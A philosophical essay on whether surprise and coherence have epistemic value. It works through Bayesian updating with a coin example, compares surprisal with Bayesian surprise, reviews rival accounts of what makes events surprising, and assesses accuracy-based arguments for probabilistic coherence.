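# Surprise and coherence as sources of epistemic value

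## The question and the ideas it rests on

Epistemic value is goodness from the standpoint of knowing or believing truly, apart from practical use. True beliefs have this value, and on most accounts so do knowledge and understanding. It is less clear whether surprise and coherence have it. An observation is surprising to the extent that it conflicts with what a person's beliefs led them to expect. Beliefs are coherent to the extent that they fit together. Both notions have more exact versions. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026), for instance, separates the improbability of an outcome from the size of the resulting change in someone's beliefs.

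During the solar eclipse of May 29, 1919, astronomers on two expeditions that Arthur Eddington helped plan observed starlight bending as it passed the Sun. Einstein's general theory of relativity entails this bending. The result still surprised physicists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* recounts, and they took it as strong support for the theory. What was the surprise worth? One answer is that it was a gain, since people learn most from what they least expected. Another is that it was a sign of failure, since physicists with better beliefs would have expected the light to bend. A third is that it was useful as a signal to revise beliefs, but otherwise neither good nor bad.

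The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) came close to treating surprise as a gain. *Moving Beyond Conventional Notions of Educational Processes* (Strand, 2011) quotes his remark that information is more valuable the less it resembles previous knowledge, other things being equal. Peirce describes surprise as vividly expecting one thing and getting something quite different. Surprise therefore depends on how a new observation relates to old beliefs, and someone with no expectations could not feel it. But Peirce's remark is about the value of information, so one can accept it and still place all of the value in what the person learns rather than in the surprise itself.

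In *Think Like Reality*, an essay on the rationality blog LessWrong, Yudkowsky (2007) treated surprise as a sign of failure. A good model gives high probability to what actually happens, so a person who finds quantum physics bizarre has learned about their own intuitions, not about physics. Yudkowsky was criticizing models that go wrong repeatedly, not those that miss once. Stuart Armstrong objected in a comment under the essay that people who find quantum mechanics strange may do better in the field than those who have trained themselves to find it normal, because they can cheerfully accept the next strange law. Yudkowsky replied to critics that a sense of strangeness still points to a fault in either the theory or the intuitions. That seems right, but it does not answer Armstrong's worry that beliefs closely fitted to the known facts may be hard to change when new facts arrive.

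Work in cognitive science fits the description of surprise as a signal. According to Munnich and Ranney (2019), a person whose beliefs match the causal structure of events absorbs new information easily, so coherence is high and surprise is low. Information that conflicts with existing beliefs is markedly surprising and triggers a change in those beliefs. Surprise can also be absent when it should occur, as in hindsight bias, where people feel that they knew a result all along. Their lack of surprise may mislead them about how good their beliefs were.

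### What can have epistemic value

These views conflict less than they appear to, because they are partly about different things. States of belief, observations, and policies of seeking observations can all have epistemic value. Before the eclipse, a physicist who gave a high probability to the bending of light had a more accurate belief than one who gave it a low probability. An observation can have epistemic value if it brings beliefs closer to the truth. A policy, such as sending telescopes to an eclipse, can have value even if the observation fails. Clouds over both sites in 1919 would have ruined the observation without making the expeditions a foolish idea. Yudkowsky was judging states of belief and Peirce was judging observations, so one can agree with Yudkowsky that the physicists' earlier beliefs were poor and with Peirce that the eclipse result was well worth having. It is still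 disputed whether the surprise made the result more valuable.

People also make valuable observations without a policy of looking for them. Whitcomb (2018), in *Some Epistemic Roles for Curiosity*, mentions what one learns by listening to a boorish drunkard. Curiosity leads to knowledge only under suitable conditions, such as a habit of weighing evidence properly, and without them it can lead to false belief.

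Whitcomb also proposes that curiosity helps keep beliefs coherent. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man sits on a beach while rain falls only in a small circle around him. He notices that this clashes with his other beliefs, and the clash makes him curious. Whitcomb proposes that the curiosity then keeps his attention on the clash and moves him to resolve it. Whitcomb also suggests that curious people notice such clashes more readily, and cites a 1972 study of schoolchildren by Maw and Maw. The more curious children more often spotted absurd sentences, such as a request to turn out the light so that the speaker can read, even when the researchers compared children of equal IQ. This correlation doesn't show whether curiosity makes children better at spotting absurdity or whether being better at spotting it makes them more curious.

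Another distinction applies to states, observations and policies alike. Something has instrumental value if it brings about something else of value, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives money as an example of instrumental value and health as an example of final value. Someone who calls surprise a mere signal denies that it has final value but allows that it may be very useful, as a smoke alarm is useful although nobody wants the noise for its own sake. Coherence, too, could be valued as a means to truth or for its own sake.

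Neither question is about enjoyment. Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, point out that people look forward to some surprises and dread others, and that surprise itself may be neutral, with the pleasure or distress coming from something else. Someone who learns the ending of a film in advance gains a true belief but enjoys the film less. That loss of enjoyment may make the belief a bad one to have, all things considered, but it does not affect any epistemic value the belief has.

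### Truth and its rivals

If surprise or coherence is a means, it must be a means to something, and the traditional candidate is truth. Veritism is the view that true belief is the fundamental epistemic good and that other epistemic goods derive their worth from it. Pritchard (2021), in *In Defence of Veritism*, observes that epistemologists once took this view for granted and no longer do.

"True belief" is usually shorthand for two aims, gaining truths and avoiding errors, which can conflict. A sceptic who gives up nearly all beliefs avoids nearly all errors but loses the truths too. The sceptic would also rarely be surprised, because they would have few expectations, so a lack of surprise is weak evidence of epistemic success.

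The best argument for veritism is perhaps that it explains why other epistemic goods are good. If true belief is the basic good, then justification is good because justified beliefs tend to be true, and simplicity may be good because a theory with fewer parts has fewer ways to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who instead treats knowledge as the basic good has trouble explaining why an unjustified true belief is better than an unjustified false one, since neither amounts to knowledge.

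Critics reply that many truths are worthless, such as the number of grains of sand on some beach. One response ties the value of true belief to curiosity, so that only truths somebody wants to know have value. Whitcomb rejects this view because people typically stop being curious about a question once they have the answer, so on a simple version of the view, a true belief would lose its value as soon as someone acquired it. Whitcomb also compares a person who knows every truth they aren't curious about with another who knows none of those truths, and the first seems better off epistemically. The comparison is persuasive, but it shows only that dull truths have some value, not that they are worth as much as interesting ones.

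Other philosophers value knowledge or understanding as well as truth, or instead of it. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates remarks that a true belief about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there as surely as knowledge does, which raises the question of why we should prefer knowledge. One possible answer is that knowledge comes from a reliable source. Linda Zagzebski objects that a good cup of coffee from a reliable machine is no better than an equally good cup from an unreliable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* discusses this as the swamping problem, because the value of the truth seems to swamp the value of whatever led to it.

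Coherence faces the same difficulty. If it is good only because coherent beliefs tend to be true, it seems to add nothing to beliefs that are already true. J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis argue that this argument must be mistaken. By similar reasoning, a means to truth would add nothing to a false belief either, so justification would never make any belief epistemically better, which is hard to accept.

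Jonathan Kvanvig argues that understanding deserves the central place that epistemologists have given to knowledge. In his view, a person understands a subject only if they grasp how their beliefs about it cohere and most of those beliefs are true. If understanding is good for its own sake, then coherence matters as part of understanding and not only as a route to truth.

Catherine Elgin ties understanding less closely to truth than Kvanvig does. No actual gas behaves as the ideal gas law describes, yet the law helps scientists understand actual gases better. Berit Brogaard objects to Kvanvig that knowing a whole subject requires coherence just as much as understanding it does. If Brogaard is right, the case for ranking understanding above knowledge is weaker, but coherence still has a role in a valuable state. None of these accounts gives surprise a comparable role.

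### Credences and a coin

Calling a belief true or false leaves out how strongly a person holds it. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The counterpart of true belief is accuracy, which is how close a credence is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if it is false. Most philosophers who work with credences also want them to obey the laws of probability, and defend this with arguments about betting losses and accuracy. If exactly one of a set of possibilities holds, a person's credences in them should not be negative and should sum to 1.

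Suppose a person about to toss a coin has a credence of 0.9 that it is fair and 0.1 that it has two heads. The credences someone has before an observation, like these, are called the prior, and the credences they have afterwards are called the posterior. A fair coin lands heads half the time and a two-headed coin always does, so the person's probability for heads before the toss is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

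Conditionalization is the rule for moving from prior to posterior. The new credence in a claim should equal the old credence in it given what the person observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the procedure into steps, which the coin can illustrate. Before the toss there are three possibilities: the coin is fair and lands heads (0.45), it is fair and lands tails (0.45), or it has two heads and lands heads (0.10).

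Suppose the coin lands heads. The person's credence in a fair coin landing tails drops to 0. The remaining credences, 0.45 in a fair coin landing heads and 0.10 in a two-headed coin, sum to 0.55, so the person divides each by 0.55 so that they sum to 1. The credence that the coin has two heads rises to about 0.18. If the coin lands tails instead, the only possibility that remains is a fair coin landing tails, and the credence in two heads falls to 0.

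| Possibility | Prior | After one head | After one tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, lands heads | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Fair coin, lands tails | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-headed coin, lands heads | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 |

For a hypothesis H and an observation E, the same calculation is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the prior credence in the hypothesis, P(E | H) is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the observation. For the hypothesis that the coin has two heads, and one toss that lands heads, this gives 0.1 × 1 / 0.55, or about 0.18.

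The rescaling preserves the ratios between the remaining possibilities. Before the toss, the person thought "fair coin, lands heads" 4.5 times as probable as "two-headed coin, lands heads", and they still think so after seeing a head, since both possibilities include that result. A credence of 0 is permanent under this rule, because any multiple of 0 is 0. After one tail, no number of heads can raise the person's credence in the two-headed hypothesis.

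Conditionalization does not settle what the prior should be. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require it to be unbiased, which many of them take to mean spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Someone who began with a credence of 0.5 in each kind of coin would, after seeing one head, have a credence of about 0.67 that the coin has two heads. Two people with different priors can therefore see the same toss, both conditionalize on it and still disagree.

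When a coin is tossed repeatedly, the person applies the rule after each toss. Morton (2014), in *surprise*, remarks that a fair coin lands heads four times in a row one time in sixteen, so nobody should be surprised that such runs occur, yet people are surprised at the fourth head. For the person in the example, four heads in a row raise the credence that the coin is two-headed from 0.1 to 0.18, then 0.31, 0.47 and 0.64. Just before the fourth toss, the person's probability for another head was already about 0.74, so the fourth head was not itself improbable.

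Following the rule does not guarantee progress on every toss. If the coin is fair, a first head lowers the person's credence in the truth from 0.9 to 0.82, even though the person has reasoned correctly. A tail would have settled the matter. Tossing the coin can still be a good policy even though some tosses mislead.

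## What makes an observation surprising

The improbability of an observation and the change it makes to someone's beliefs each have a standard measure. Surprisal measures improbability. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a person gave to what happened:

surprisal of E = −log₂ P(E).

With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. An observation with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits, and a certain one has 0. The surprisal of a series of observations, such as coin tosses, is the sum of the individual surprisals, provided the person updates their credences after each observation.

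Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation moves beliefs. It is the divergence of the posterior from the prior:

Bayesian surprise of E = the sum, over all hypotheses H, of P(H | E) × log₂ [P(H | E) / P(H)].

Bayesian surprise is the sum, over all hypotheses, of the logarithm of the factor by which each hypothesis's credence changed, weighted by its new credence. An observation that changes no credences has a Bayesian surprise of 0, however improbable it was.

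### Ten heads and a mixed sequence

The two measures can rank observations in opposite orders. In the earlier example, a person has a credence of 0.9 that a coin is fair and 0.1 that it has two heads. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row with a probability of 1/1,024, and a two-headed coin always does, so the person's probability for ten heads is 0.9/1,024 + 0.1, or about 0.101. The sequence heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, heads, heads, tails, heads, tails can come only from a fair coin, so the person's probability for it is 0.9/1,024, or about 0.00088.

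| | Ten heads | The mixed sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.101 | 0.00088 |
| Surprisal | 3.3 bits | 10.2 bits |
| Credence afterwards that the coin is fair | 0.009 | 1 |
| Bayesian surprise | 3.2 bits | 0.15 bits |

The mixed sequence was about 115 times less probable than the ten heads, but it only confirms what the person already thought, while the ten heads overturn that belief. Each head in the run is also more probable than the one before. The first has a surprisal of about 0.9 bits and the tenth about 0.01, because by then the person is nearly sure that the coin has two heads.

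Bayesian surprise equals surprisal minus the average surprisal that the observation would still have had for someone who knew which coin it was, weighted by the posterior credences. For someone who knew that the coin was fair, the mixed sequence would still have had a surprisal of exactly 10 bits. Those 10 bits come from the randomness of the flips, and only the remaining 0.15 bits are about the coin. For the ten heads, nearly all of the surprisal is about the coin.

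The direction of the divergence matters too. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) follows earlier work in measuring the divergence of the prior from the posterior instead. On that version, the mixed sequence has infinite Bayesian surprise because it takes the credence in two heads from 0.1 to exactly 0. This happens only because a single tail can refute the two-heads hypothesis for certain. If the suspect coin landed heads 99% of the time instead of always, the reversed measure would give about 2.2 bits for the mixed sequence and 5.6 for the ten heads, so the ten heads would again have the larger Bayesian surprise.

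### Eighteen definitions

Surprisal and Bayesian surprise are two of many measures of surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare ten existing measures, most of which have two versions when the environment can change without warning, for a total of 18 definitions. To compare them within the same framework, the researchers imagine an agent that believes its observations are produced by a hidden state of the world that may change suddenly. They then sort the definitions into four groups by what each one measures.

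| Group | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction surprise | How unexpected the observation was | Surprisal |
| Change-point detection surprise | How strongly the observation suggests that the world has just changed | Bayes Factor surprise |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | How badly the observation fits the agent's belief, allowing for how firmly the agent held it | Confidence Corrected surprise |
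| Information gain surprise | How far the agent's beliefs moved | Bayesian surprise |

Bayes Factor surprise is the probability of an observation under the agent's initial beliefs divided by its probability under the agent's current beliefs. Suppose someone starts by giving tails a probability of 0.5, then sees a coin land heads so often that they lower it to 0.01. If the coin then lands tails, the ratio is 50, and they should wonder whether somebody has swapped the coin. An observation with a probability of 0.01 under both the initial and current beliefs has a ratio of 1, which gives no reason to suspect a change. This kind of surprise can control how fast an agent learns.

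Confidence Corrected surprise measures how far an agent's current belief diverges from the belief that someone with no prior opinion would form from the new observation alone. Suppose two people both give heads a probability of 0.5, one because they have seen thousands of tosses split evenly between heads and tails, the other because they know nothing about the coin. A head has a surprisal of 1 bit for both, but a higher Confidence Corrected surprise for the experienced person. That result is odd for a single head, but the measure is more attractive when a confident prediction turns out wrong, as when someone who trusted a forecast of sunshine sees snow.

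Some of the 18 definitions are hard or impossible to tell apart in experiments. One of them, the state prediction error, is 1 minus the probability of what happened, so it always rises and falls with surprisal. An experiment therefore cannot show which of the two better tracks a brain signal, at least if the analysis allows for curved relationships as well as straight ones. Modirshanechi and colleagues also prove that Bayes Factor surprise and surprisal always rise and fall together when the agent's initial beliefs make every observation equally probable, as they do in most of the experiments they list. Evidence that people or brains respond to "surprise" therefore often leaves open which kind they respond to. Experiments can, however, distinguish surprisal from Bayesian surprise.

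### Why the improbable is often unsurprising

Baras and Na'aman note in their paper's abstract that the abstract has exactly 190 words. A reader who thought every length from 101 to 300 words equally likely would assign this fact a surprisal of about 7.6 bits, more than twice that of the ten heads. Yet nobody finds it surprising, so low probability is not enough to make an observation surprising, and philosophers have looked for what else is needed.

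Two events can be equally improbable even though only one of them seems surprising. Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, compares ten rolls of a die that land 1642346124 with ten that land 5555555555. Each sequence has a probability of about 1 in 60 million if the die is fair, but only the fives look suspicious. *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares a person who wins a lottery with a billion tickets with one who wins three lotteries with a thousand tickets each. The odds are the same, but only the triple win seems surprising.

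Bostrom quotes an answer suggested by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s. A thousand heads in a row would change our view of the penny's chances, although the run was no more improbable than any other sequence. Paul Horwich developed the idea in a 1982 book, reissued as *Probability and Evidence* (2016). He observes that surprise does not require an active expectation, since an explosion of the moon would surprise people who had never thought about it. He then proposes that an event is surprising only if it casts doubt on the beliefs about the circumstances that made it seem improbable. Ten heads cast doubt on the belief that the coin is fair, lowering its probability from 0.9 to 0.009, while the mixed sequence raises it to 1.

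Baras points out that readers have interpreted Horwich's proposal in two ways. The first requires the event to make the background beliefs much less probable, while the second requires some rival view of the circumstances that would make the event highly probable. An event can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, an event with a probability of 0.001 might lower the probability of a background belief from 0.9 to 0.5 even though the event has a probability of only 0.005 if that belief is false. Horwich told Baras in correspondence that the first reading is the official one.

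The second reading has a serious problem, because every sequence of rolls has a rival explanation. If a magician with a special liking for that sequence controlled the die, the sequence would be highly probable. Requiring the rival explanation to have a reasonable prior probability rules out most hypotheses about magicians. But Bayes' rule then already accounts for the suspicion, so the notion of surprise adds nothing.

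Baras objects that the first reading may have the order backwards. Perhaps we doubt the die because the fives call for an explanation, rather than the other way around. Horwich's order seems right, at least for the coin. Ten heads are 1,024 times as probable if the coin is two-headed as they are if it is fair, so conditionalizing on them raises our doubt that the coin is fair, without any appeal to surprise. The objection is more troubling for philosophers who want surprise to be an independent reason for doubt.

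George Schlesinger offered a counterexample, which Bostrom also recounts. A tornado touches down in three places and destroys one house in each, and all three houses turn out to belong to the same man, who owned no others. This is surprising even though there is no obvious tidy explanation and nobody seriously doubts that the tornado moved by chance. Schlesinger proposed instead that a surprising event is improbable in kind as well as in detail. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses, 252 have exactly five heads, so a mixed sequence belongs to a common kind, while only two sequences consist of a single repeated face.

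This account handles many cases well, but it needs a rule for choosing which kinds count. The mixed sequence also belongs to the kind "sequences identical to this one", which has only one member. If the kinds that count are those that people find noteworthy, then whether an observation is surprising depends partly on people's interests.

David Harker proposed that surprises are contrary to expectation. *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) accepts that a surprising event must be improbable but argues that Horwich's definition misses important features of surprise. *Making sense of surprise* describes an experiment that gives some support to the focus on expectations. Participants read about a race with two laps to go, in which a runner called Erik was either in a large group with all the others or second, behind a single leader and far ahead of the rest. Those who read that he was second thought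 him more likely to win (37.4% against 14.1%) but rated a win by him as slightly more surprising (4.16 against 3.96 on a five-point scale). A plausible explanation is that they had a definite expectation that the leader would win, which Erik's victory would contradict. The difference in surprise ratings is small, but a purely probabilistic account predicts a difference in the opposite direction.

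Harker's account depends on what counts as an expectation. Readers of the abstract had no view about its exact length, so 190 words contradicted no expectation. But if asked beforehand whether it would have exactly 190 words, they would have said no. *Probability and proximity in surprise* (Shogenji 2021) proposes replacing low probability with distance from the truth. That seems to suit this case, since a reader who guessed 200 words was nearly right. It is less clear how it would apply to lottery winners, who are not near or far from one another in any obvious way.

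Baras and Na'aman add significance, a factor unrelated to probability. They hold that surprise is fitting when a fact is both unexpected and significant to the person, and that this significance can be personal, moral, epistemic or aesthetic. If Nostradamus had predicted the winners of a modern lottery, their win would be epistemically significant because it would be a reason to revise our beliefs about what humans can do. If a couple won on their 53rd anniversary with their 533rd ticket, filled out at 5:33, the pattern would have aesthetic significance even if it meant nothing. They also deny that a surprising fact must be improbable. The sum 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + 0.0000008 + …, built from the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …), equals exactly 1/89. This is surprising even though it is a necessary truth and so has a probability of 1.

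The accounts give different results for a lottery that someone is bound to win, though on all of them it is unsurprising that someone won. The table shows what they imply about the abstract and about two possible winners.

| What makes something surprising | The abstract has 190 words | A stranger wins | A friend wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability alone | Surprising | Surprising | Surprising |
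| Doubt about the circumstances (Horwich) | Unsurprising | Unsurprising | Unsurprising |
| Improbable in kind (Schlesinger) | Unsurprising | Unsurprising | Surprising |
| Contrary to expectation (Harker) | Unclear | Unclear | Surprising |
| Unexpected and significant (Baras and Na'aman) | Unsurprising | Unsurprising | Surprising |

The entries for Schlesinger assume ordinary kinds, such as "a friend of mine wins" and "some stranger wins". Horwich's account gives the least intuitive result for a friend's win, because such a win is hardly any reason to think somebody rigged the draw. Baras and Na'aman's account matches ordinary judgements best, but it yields no single scale. They admit that it does not settle whether winning a million euros in a thousand-ticket lottery is more or less surprising than winning a thousand euros in a million-ticket one.

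Another possible objection is that significance explains joy, not surprise. Baras and Na'aman reply that surprise is something people feel, and that it would be odd to feel as surprised by winning one dollar as by winning a million at the same odds. Readers who do not share that intuition have little reason to accept the reply.

### Being surprised and being rightly surprised

So far "surprising" has meant whatever deserves surprise, which may differ from what causes it. Baras and Na'aman describe someone who walks past a row of their friends' bicycles on their birthday, doesn't infer that there is a party, and is astonished to find one upstairs. Their surprise is unfitting because they should have expected the party. An unjustified expectation can also prevent surprise. A man wakes up with a baseless hunch that he will meet a childhood friend, and then does. Surprise would have been fitting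 if he had not had the hunch. Baras and Na'aman conclude that a fact is surprising only if the person did not expect it and had no good reason to.

Actual surprise is an emotion, which Morton describes as a mixture of defence and inquiry. A person who opens the door to find a friend about to knock leaps back as if from an attacker. A scientist who finds that six of ten infected mice have recovered overnight searches their memory for ways these might be different mice. Morton argues that the two reactions are closely related. Like other emotions, surprise makes extra resources available quickly, at the risk that they do not suit the situation.

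For Morton, surprise is unhelpful when there is nothing to re-examine. Old light bulbs fail at a known rate, so a person whose bulb burns out has no reason to rethink how bulbs work, but would have one if a new bulb blinked in what looked like Morse code. Surprise that seems unhelpful can still be useful, because people often simplify by treating an unlikely outcome as impossible, and surprise prompts them to consider it again. Surprise therefore partly corrects for earlier shortcuts, and someone who had kept track of the probabilities would need it less.

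Philosophers disagree about whether a long run of heads is surprising when the coin is known to be fair. Martin Smith's *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* argues that even the run in its title, which comes from a Tom Stoppard play, should not surprise anyone. As Baras and Na'aman reconstruct it, the argument relies on the principle that if two independent events are each unsurprising, it is also unsurprising that both happen. Each head is unsurprising, so the whole run must be too. Baras and Na'aman reject the principle because two events can be less expected together than either is alone, just as they can be less probable together. Someone can expect heads as much as tails on every toss and still firmly expect not to see 92 heads in a row.

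Smith and Baras and Na'aman disagree less than they seem to. Smith ties rational surprise to a need for investigation, and if the coin is known to be fair, there is nothing to investigate. Baras and Na'aman agree that there is nothing to investigate but think surprise can still be fitting. Baras makes a similar distinction in defending Horwich against Schlesinger and Harker, who had objected that a run of fives stays surprising even when we know that the die is fair. Baras replies that the run still feels surprising but no longer calls for an explanation. By contrast, when an unexamined coin has landed heads a thousand times, another head surprises nobody, but the run still needs explaining.

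People are also more surprised by coincidences that happen to them than by coincidences that happen to others, as the psychologist Ruma Falk found. On the significance account, this need not be the egocentric bias that some researchers have taken it to be, because people's own coincidences usually matter more to them. But those coincidences are no better as evidence, so it would be a mistake to take the stronger feeling as a sign of stronger evidence.

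### Which notion each answer needs

If surprise is valuable because we learn from it, it should be measured by Bayesian surprise rather than surprisal. Surprisal is highest for noise, such as a long string of random digits, which is extremely improbable but teaches us almost nothing. Bayesian surprise is still only a rough guide to epistemic gain, because it measures how far beliefs move, not whether they move towards the truth. If a fair coin happens to land heads ten times, the person in the example ends up 99% sure of a falsehood after 3.2 bits of Bayesian surprise. Whether an agent should seek observations for their expected Bayesian surprise, also called expected information gain, is a separate question.

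Feelings of surprise may have another kind of epistemic value, which lies in what they help people to know. Morton suggests that people find it reassuring when details go against their expectations, partly because this is a sign that the expectations did not produce the details. Boardman (2026), in *The surprise account of modal knowledge acquisition*, gives surprise a role in how people learn what is possible.

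To treat surprise as a signal, we need a notion of rightful surprise, and something close to Horwich's seems best. A useful signal should occur when an observation gives reason to doubt the beliefs that made it improbable, but not when the observation is merely improbable, like the exact length of an abstract. Bayes Factor surprise is a similar numerical measure for the special case in which the doubt is about whether the world has changed. The surprise people actually feel is a less reliable signal, because it also responds to friendship, patterns and money.

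Someone who treats surprise as a failure should measure it by surprisal, because their complaint is that a person gave too little probability to what happened. But raw surprisal can overstate the failure, since some of it may be unavoidable even for someone who knew what kind of coin it was. The person who saw the mixed sequence had a surprisal of 10.15 bits, and someone who knew that the coin was fair would have had 10, so only 0.15 bits reflect a shortcoming in the person's beliefs. If the coin has two heads, someone who knew this would have had no surprisal from ten heads, so the whole 3.3 bits count against the person. Even then, the person's credences obeyed the laws of probability throughout, so their beliefs could be inaccurate, and the run of heads surprising, without any incoherence in that sense.

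## What makes beliefs coherent, and what coherence is worth

Credences that obey the laws of probability are probabilistically coherent. Philosophers also call a set of beliefs coherent when its members support one another, that is, make one another more probable. Bovens and Hartmann (2004), in *Coherence*, borrow an example from the philosopher Laurence BonJour. The beliefs "all ravens are black", "this bird is a raven" and "this bird is black" support one another, while "this chair is brown", "electrons are negatively charged" and "today is Thursday" are unrelated.

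Someone can hold either set with credences that obey the laws of probability, so an argument for probabilistic coherence is not an argument for having beliefs that support one another, though the shared name makes the two easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* separates them for this reason. Theories of mutual support usually assume that the probabilities are coherent and concern how closely those probabilities tie the beliefs together.

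### Betting losses and the Brier score

Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. These credences are incoherent because they sum to 1.2 instead of 1. One argument against them uses bets and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain should think 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. By the same reasoning, this person should also pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the person spends $1.20 to get $1 back.

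One reply is that the person could refuse to bet. Losing money is also a practical harm, and epistemic value is supposed to be separate from practical use. The bets may still reveal a fault in the credences, but the argument does not show why the fault is epistemic.

The accuracy argument does explain this. It uses a scoring rule, a formula that penalises credences by their distance from the truth. The best-known one is the Brier score, which squares the distance between each credence and the ideal (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adds up the results. If it rains, the person's penalty is

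(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

If it stays dry, the two terms swap places and the penalty is again 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 get a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 whether or not it rains, so the person would have been more accurate with those. One option dominates another when it does better however things turn out.

The same repair works for any incoherent pair of credences in a claim and its negation. If the credences are a and b, subtracting half of the excess, a + b − 1, from each makes them sum to 1. This lowers the penalty by (a + b − 1)²/2 whether or not the claim is true. For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the reduction is 0.02. The coherent pairs lie on a straight line between the two ideal points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it brings the credences closer to both ideal points.

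A coherent person can be less accurate than an incoherent one. If it rains, someone with coherent credences of 0.01 in rain and 0.99 in no rain gets a penalty of 1.96, nearly four times that of the incoherent person. The accuracy argument shows only that the incoherent person could have done slightly better without knowing anything about the weather.

### The general theorem

The philosopher James Joyce gave an argument of this kind in 1998 for credences in any finite number of claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out a more recent version, which has three premises:

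1. The measure of epistemic value is continuous, so that a tiny change in credences never makes a sudden difference.
2. The measure is strictly proper. This means that anyone with coherent credences expects them to score better than any alternative.
3. It is irrational to hold dominated credences if nothing dominates the credences that would replace them.

The first two premises imply that for any incoherent credences, some coherent credences dominate them, and that nothing dominates coherent credences. Together with the third premise, this implies that incoherent credences are irrational. Veritists, who think that accuracy is the only basic epistemic value, can then explain why coherence is good without treating it as a separate value, because people with incoherent credences miss out on accuracy that was certain to be available.

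Strict propriety does most of the work. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain who considers switching to a credence of x expects a Brier penalty of 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4x² on that claim, which is lowest when x is 0.6. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.6(1 − x) + 0.4x, which is lowest when x is 1. The person would then expect to do better by becoming certain of rain, without any new evidence. The Brier score is strictly proper and plain distance is not. (The logarithmic score, which penalises a person by the surprisal of the truth, is strictly proper too.)

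The choice of measure matters, because plain distance can favour incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* considers three claims, exactly one of which is true. Suppose they say which of three runners will win a race. Credences of 1/3 in each have a total distance from the truth of 4/3, whoever wins. Credences of 0 in all three have a total distance of only 1, although they imply certainty that nobody will win. The Brier score reverses the order, giving the credences of 1/3 a penalty of 0.67 and the credences of 0 a penalty of 1.

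Defenders of the argument therefore need a reason to require strict propriety. Joyce argued in 2009 that any coherent set of credences could be the only rational response to some evidence, such as learning that the credences match the objective chances. If a measure made some alternative look just as good, a person could rationally switch to it, so the original set would not be the only rational response. Alan Hájek objects that claims about chances may not have chances of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the same worry could apply to claims about ethics or mathematics.

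Gallow's related argument in *Learning & Value Change* relies on the idea that people should not change their credences without evidence. This is perhaps the most persuasive consideration, since a measure of accuracy seems bad if it would have people become certain of whatever is more likely than not. But it won't persuade a critic who doubts that coherent credences deserve protection from such changes.

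### Objections to the accuracy argument

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that accuracy can conflict with evidence. Suppose someone knows only that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. On the Brier score, every set of credences that dominates these has a credence in heads other than 0.7. The coherent ones put it between about 0.53 and 0.57. To adopt any of the dominating sets, the person would have to abandon a credence that matches the known chance, and it is unclear why they should.

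One could reply that the person should instead lower their credence in tails from 0.6 to 0.3. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 do not dominate 0.7 and 0.6, because they do worse if the coin lands tails. But if the chance of heads is 0.7, their expected penalty is 0.42, compared with 0.51 for the original credences. This seems to be the right advice, but it relies on deferring to known chances as well as avoiding dominated credences.

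Another objection is that credences can affect the truth of what they are about. Imagine a mind-reader who will make a claim true if a person has credences of 0.8 in it and 0.1 in its negation. For any other credences, the mind-reader will make the claim false if the person's credence in it is above 0.5 and true otherwise. The incoherent credences of 0.8 and 0.1 get a Brier penalty of 0.05, while coherent credences get at least 0.50. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew accept that incoherence is rational here and restrict the argument to cases where credences do not influence the truth. That restriction matters little for beliefs about the weather, but may matter more for beliefs about one's own future success.

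Jennifer Carr asks what happens when people can also change which claims they have opinions about. Someone with credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain could halve the penalty by having no opinion about "no rain". Averaging the penalties instead of adding them does not solve the problem, because someone whose only opinion is that it will either rain or not gets a perfect score. The argument therefore works only if the set of claims is fixed. It gives no guidance on which questions to have opinions about, so it cannot be used against a sceptic who avoids error by believing almost nothing.

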